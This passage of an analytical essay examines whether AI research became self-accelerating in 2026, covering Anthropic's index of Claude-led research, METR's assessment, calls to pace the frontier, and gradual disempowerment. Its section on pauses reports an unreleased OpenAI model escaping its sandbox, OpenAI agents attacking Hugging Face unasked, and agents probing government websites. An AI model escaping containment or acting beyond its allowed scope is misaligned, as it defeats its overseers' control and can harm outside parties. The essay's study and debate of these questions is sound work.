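The example with chips is also unrealistic in other ways. A thousand AI systems may repeat each other's work, as Price's apple pickers did. Running experiments and building factories takes time. If machines did nine-tenths of the steps instantly but people had to do the rest at their old speed, research could go only ten times as fast. And transistors can't be smaller than a few atoms. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, Birchenall, whose essay was about the failure of the doomsday curve, concluded that AI's present rate of progress can be real and important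 without leading to endless acceleration. But his warning applies equally to extrapolating the slower growth since 1960, because that trend also depends on conditions that could change, above all the need for researchers to be human.

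## AI laboratories in 2026: whether research now drives itself

Researchers at AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. If machines could take over research, progress would no longer depend on a growing supply of human researchers, and the feedback that weakened in the twentieth century might return. Two essays say, in different senses, that a takeoff or an intelligence explosion has already begun.

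### A takeoff and a society of thought

"We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing can return, so the metaphor suggests that nobody can turn back. Altman's reasons mostly concern speed. He reported that some scientists were already two or three times as productive with AI, and he expected several feedback loops to combine. As *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarizes it, AI improves research, which leads to better AI and to robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI.

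Altman called the present stage a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design better successors. He was therefore claiming the very early stage of a singularity in Good's sense. Feedback can stay weak indefinitely, as it did in pencil-making, so assessing the claim requires measuring how strong the feedback is. *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that people argued heatedly about the claim on social media. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was reassuring people about something that would go badly by default. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026 Altman was thinking about "the next thing" after superintelligence.

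Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, write that the explosion is "already here", but they mean a social one rather than the kind Good described. In their view, earlier intelligence explosions happened when minds joined into new social units, not when individual brains improved. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than anyone who worked in them. AI would be the next step, with billions of people working alongside hundreds of billions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

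Their historical example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. They call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent than he was". The system did something the scribe could not do alone, but the pencil industry also does things that no one person could do alone. Someone else at the temple may also have understood the grain economy well.

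Their newest evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, they and their colleagues found that the steps often read like a debate in which different voices argue, question and check each other, which they call a "society of thought". When they strengthened the debate, the models did better on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to argue, but training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to increase this behaviour.

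This is a striking result about reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model contains a society. One person can also argue with herself about whether to take a job. The voices all come from one network with one training history, so they probably share many blind spots that debate among them is unlikely to expose. ATLAS and CMS could check each other because they had worked separately. The experiment also shows only that debate helps, whereas Evans and colleagues say it accounts for the models' advantage.

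By their definition, an intelligence explosion could be under way even if AI models never improved again, because people and agents would still be forming new groups. They also draw a conclusion about Good's version, warning against policies to prevent a single runaway mind, "a technology that may never exist". That conclusion doesn't follow, because ten thousand AI agents doing research at one company would be plural and social but might still improve AI faster and faster.

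One proposal is for people to build institutions for AI agents, with defined roles like those in a courtroom, and to have some AI systems check others. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring software. Farrell and Shalizi, who consider AI a social technology, are also interested in institutions.

Petter Holme, who had found only glimmers of collective intelligence in science, admires this group's research but finds the essay's argument hollow. The argument is that AI agents will be more intelligent together than alone because people are. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, Holme (2026) answers that groups also make their members stupider, and he asks what would happen if the two effects now canceled out. In that case, collective intelligence would have produced the knowledge that developers feed into AI, but neither people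 nor agents could get much further. He says nobody knows whether this is so. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people with a vested interest in them, and the essay's three authors are all affiliated with Google.

Holme's evidence for collective stupidity includes the shrinking returns from academic science, but these could equally mean that the remaining problems are harder. He recommends finding out before going further, and giving up analogies with human society, though he admits he has just used one. AI companies are a good place to look for the wall he describes because they test their models constantly.

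### Two years of progress in one

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by the middle of 2027, though six months of data is little to base it on.

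The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company crosses when its models improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic plans to monitor all of its AI development and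 make its AI harder to steal by the time it crosses the threshold (80,000 Hours, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*), so it had some reason to prefer a figure below 2.

Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal test scores and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

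The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate depends a good deal on three unreleased models, and Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and otherwise no change of pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Many of the tasks have clear right answers, so the result may not extend to messier work.

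METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would show competitors how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) wrote that the report "is missing too much".

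An outsider who accepts METR's conclusion relies on trust in the way Hardwig described. There is no check of the kind that ATLAS and CMS gave each other, because no second group has examined the same data at Anthropic. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access.

Anthropic's employees believe that the best internal model makes them about 12 times as productive, twice what they reported a few months earlier for a previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These figures come from informal polls and interviews, which are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made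 them 19 percent slower.

### A steeper line or a rising curve

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not work on the report, calculated a similar number. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how well the training methods use that power. If each normally contributes half of all progress, and overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, the methods must be improving three times as fast as before.

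Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of improvement ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If speed grows with the square root of the researchers' work, tripling the speed with no extra experiments takes nine times the work. Cotra raises this to about ten because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. She thinks this agrees surprisingly well with the employees' figure of 12. But the square root is a simplifying assumption. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would take only about five times the work.

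According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. This doubling alone is not an intelligence explosion, because feedback strong enough for a singularity in Good's sense would make the rate keep increasing. A year of scores from a few models can't reliably show whether that is happening.

Cotra argues that feedback may be growing even if progress follows a straight line. Because new ideas get harder to find, Anthropic's progress would have slowed again if AI's help had stayed constant and the numbers of people and computers had grown only at their old rates. So if the faster pace has lasted, AI's contribution must have grown. She says a naive extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year.

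Whether this continues depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the work, as in the example of AI systems doing research on chips. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, which counts against Holme's wall, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Research at Anthropic seems to speed up further research, but nobody has shown that this feedback could sustain an explosion. The research also still needs people. METR's researchers heard that AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting people, although they saw signs that it would soon do more on its own. In the week the report came out, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

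### Calls to slow down

Some people inside the AI companies wanted to slow this process. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to.

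Amodei wanted every leading company to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He did not propose to stop, and he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the simple ones of that time. But he wrote that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

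According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with it. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On September 29 he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but that nobody can enforce in court.

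OpenAI had already paused advanced training after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it paused again because agents had probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These pauses are hard to reconcile with Altman's event horizon, since his own company could evidently stop training temporarily.

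On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers moved to safety and monitoring, and Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security flaws, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

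Amodei also set a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to investors and competitors, who make it costly to wait longer.

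The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50. He now thinks the offer is closer to 85 and that the driver needs to stop.

Häggström supposes for the sake of argument that Claude would take six more generations to get from the start of full self-improvement to a dangerous level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei said he wanted. The actual delay would be shorter in either case, because the previous model could keep working on its successor during the wait.

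### What one company's pause achieves

A company that pauses alone can delay the world's most advanced model by no more than its lead over its nearest rival. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead. A six-week pause would delay that model by six weeks, but a six-month pause would delay it by only two months, because the rival would overtake Anthropic.

A pause can still prevent accidents at the company that pauses. OpenAI did not need Google's cooperation to stop its own agents from probing government websites. The bomb was different, because one country's restraint did little for its safety unless others also held back. But a pause does not protect a company from a rival's mistakes, and the company may lose customers while it waits.

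Amodei thinks a careful company can influence the others in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He thinks this does more harm than good if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

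Few companies can train the most advanced models, which should make a joint halt easier, just as small numbers helped the biologists before Asilomar. But the biologists risked a few months of work, whereas AI companies have investors who expect growth. OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models that autumn while promising to moderate their pace, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

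Amodei now says that only a law can make every company comply. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also hold back models above certain levels of ability until safety had improved to match, though he gives no figures for those levels. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

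The US government could slow much of the field, because most of the leading companies are American. Trump's refusal shows only that he doesn't want to. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any law they passed to slow it, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, but China may well not agree to both.

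Any limit would also require regulators to know how quickly a company is progressing. In August, readers of Anthropic's public report could not have known how close the company thought it was to its own threshold. Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR employees access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones, but the arrangement depends on the company's consent.

### Institutions that may stop needing people

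In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI agent escaping. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to take part in them. If AI could replace people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

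A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when its citizens are sick, badly educated or on strike. If it came to rely on taxes from highly automated companies, as some governments rely on oil, it could neglect many of its citizens without losing revenue. Kulveit and his colleagues think that such changes would reinforce each other. Companies with few employees would have money to lobby for rules that suit them, and voters with less economic power would find it harder to resist. Competition would push in the same direction, as in Dafoe's theory, because a company or country that kept people in roles that machines could do faster and more cheaply might fall behind.

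Being needed doesn't always protect people. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved and treated them terribly. Being needed helps mainly when people can refuse to work, as British coal miners did when they went on strike in early 1974. This objection doesn't make the future any safer, because a strike would achieve little against an employer who could use machines instead.

Governments also support people whose work they don't need. Pensioners receive a large share of public spending in most rich countries, and they keep it largely because they vote. Norway has relied partly on oil income since the 1970s and is still a democracy with generous public services. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and the state kept a large share of that income. People might similarly keep control of an automated economy if they settled who owns it and who taxes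 it before they lost their bargaining power.

Another objection is that obedient AI would make people more powerful. A citizen with an expert AI adviser could notice a harmful law, understand it and organize against it. This is plausible, and Kulveit and his colleagues may underestimate it. But people can understand what is happening and still be unable to stop it alone, as in a bank run. The owners of large companies would also have more and better advisers than anyone else.

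The theory is hard to test because it describes a slow change with no particular date, but AI companies may offer early evidence. Amodei writes that when a few job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" have influence for a similar reason, since they would be hard to replace. If Claude came to lead most of Anthropic's research, the company could more easily let go of the signers it employs.
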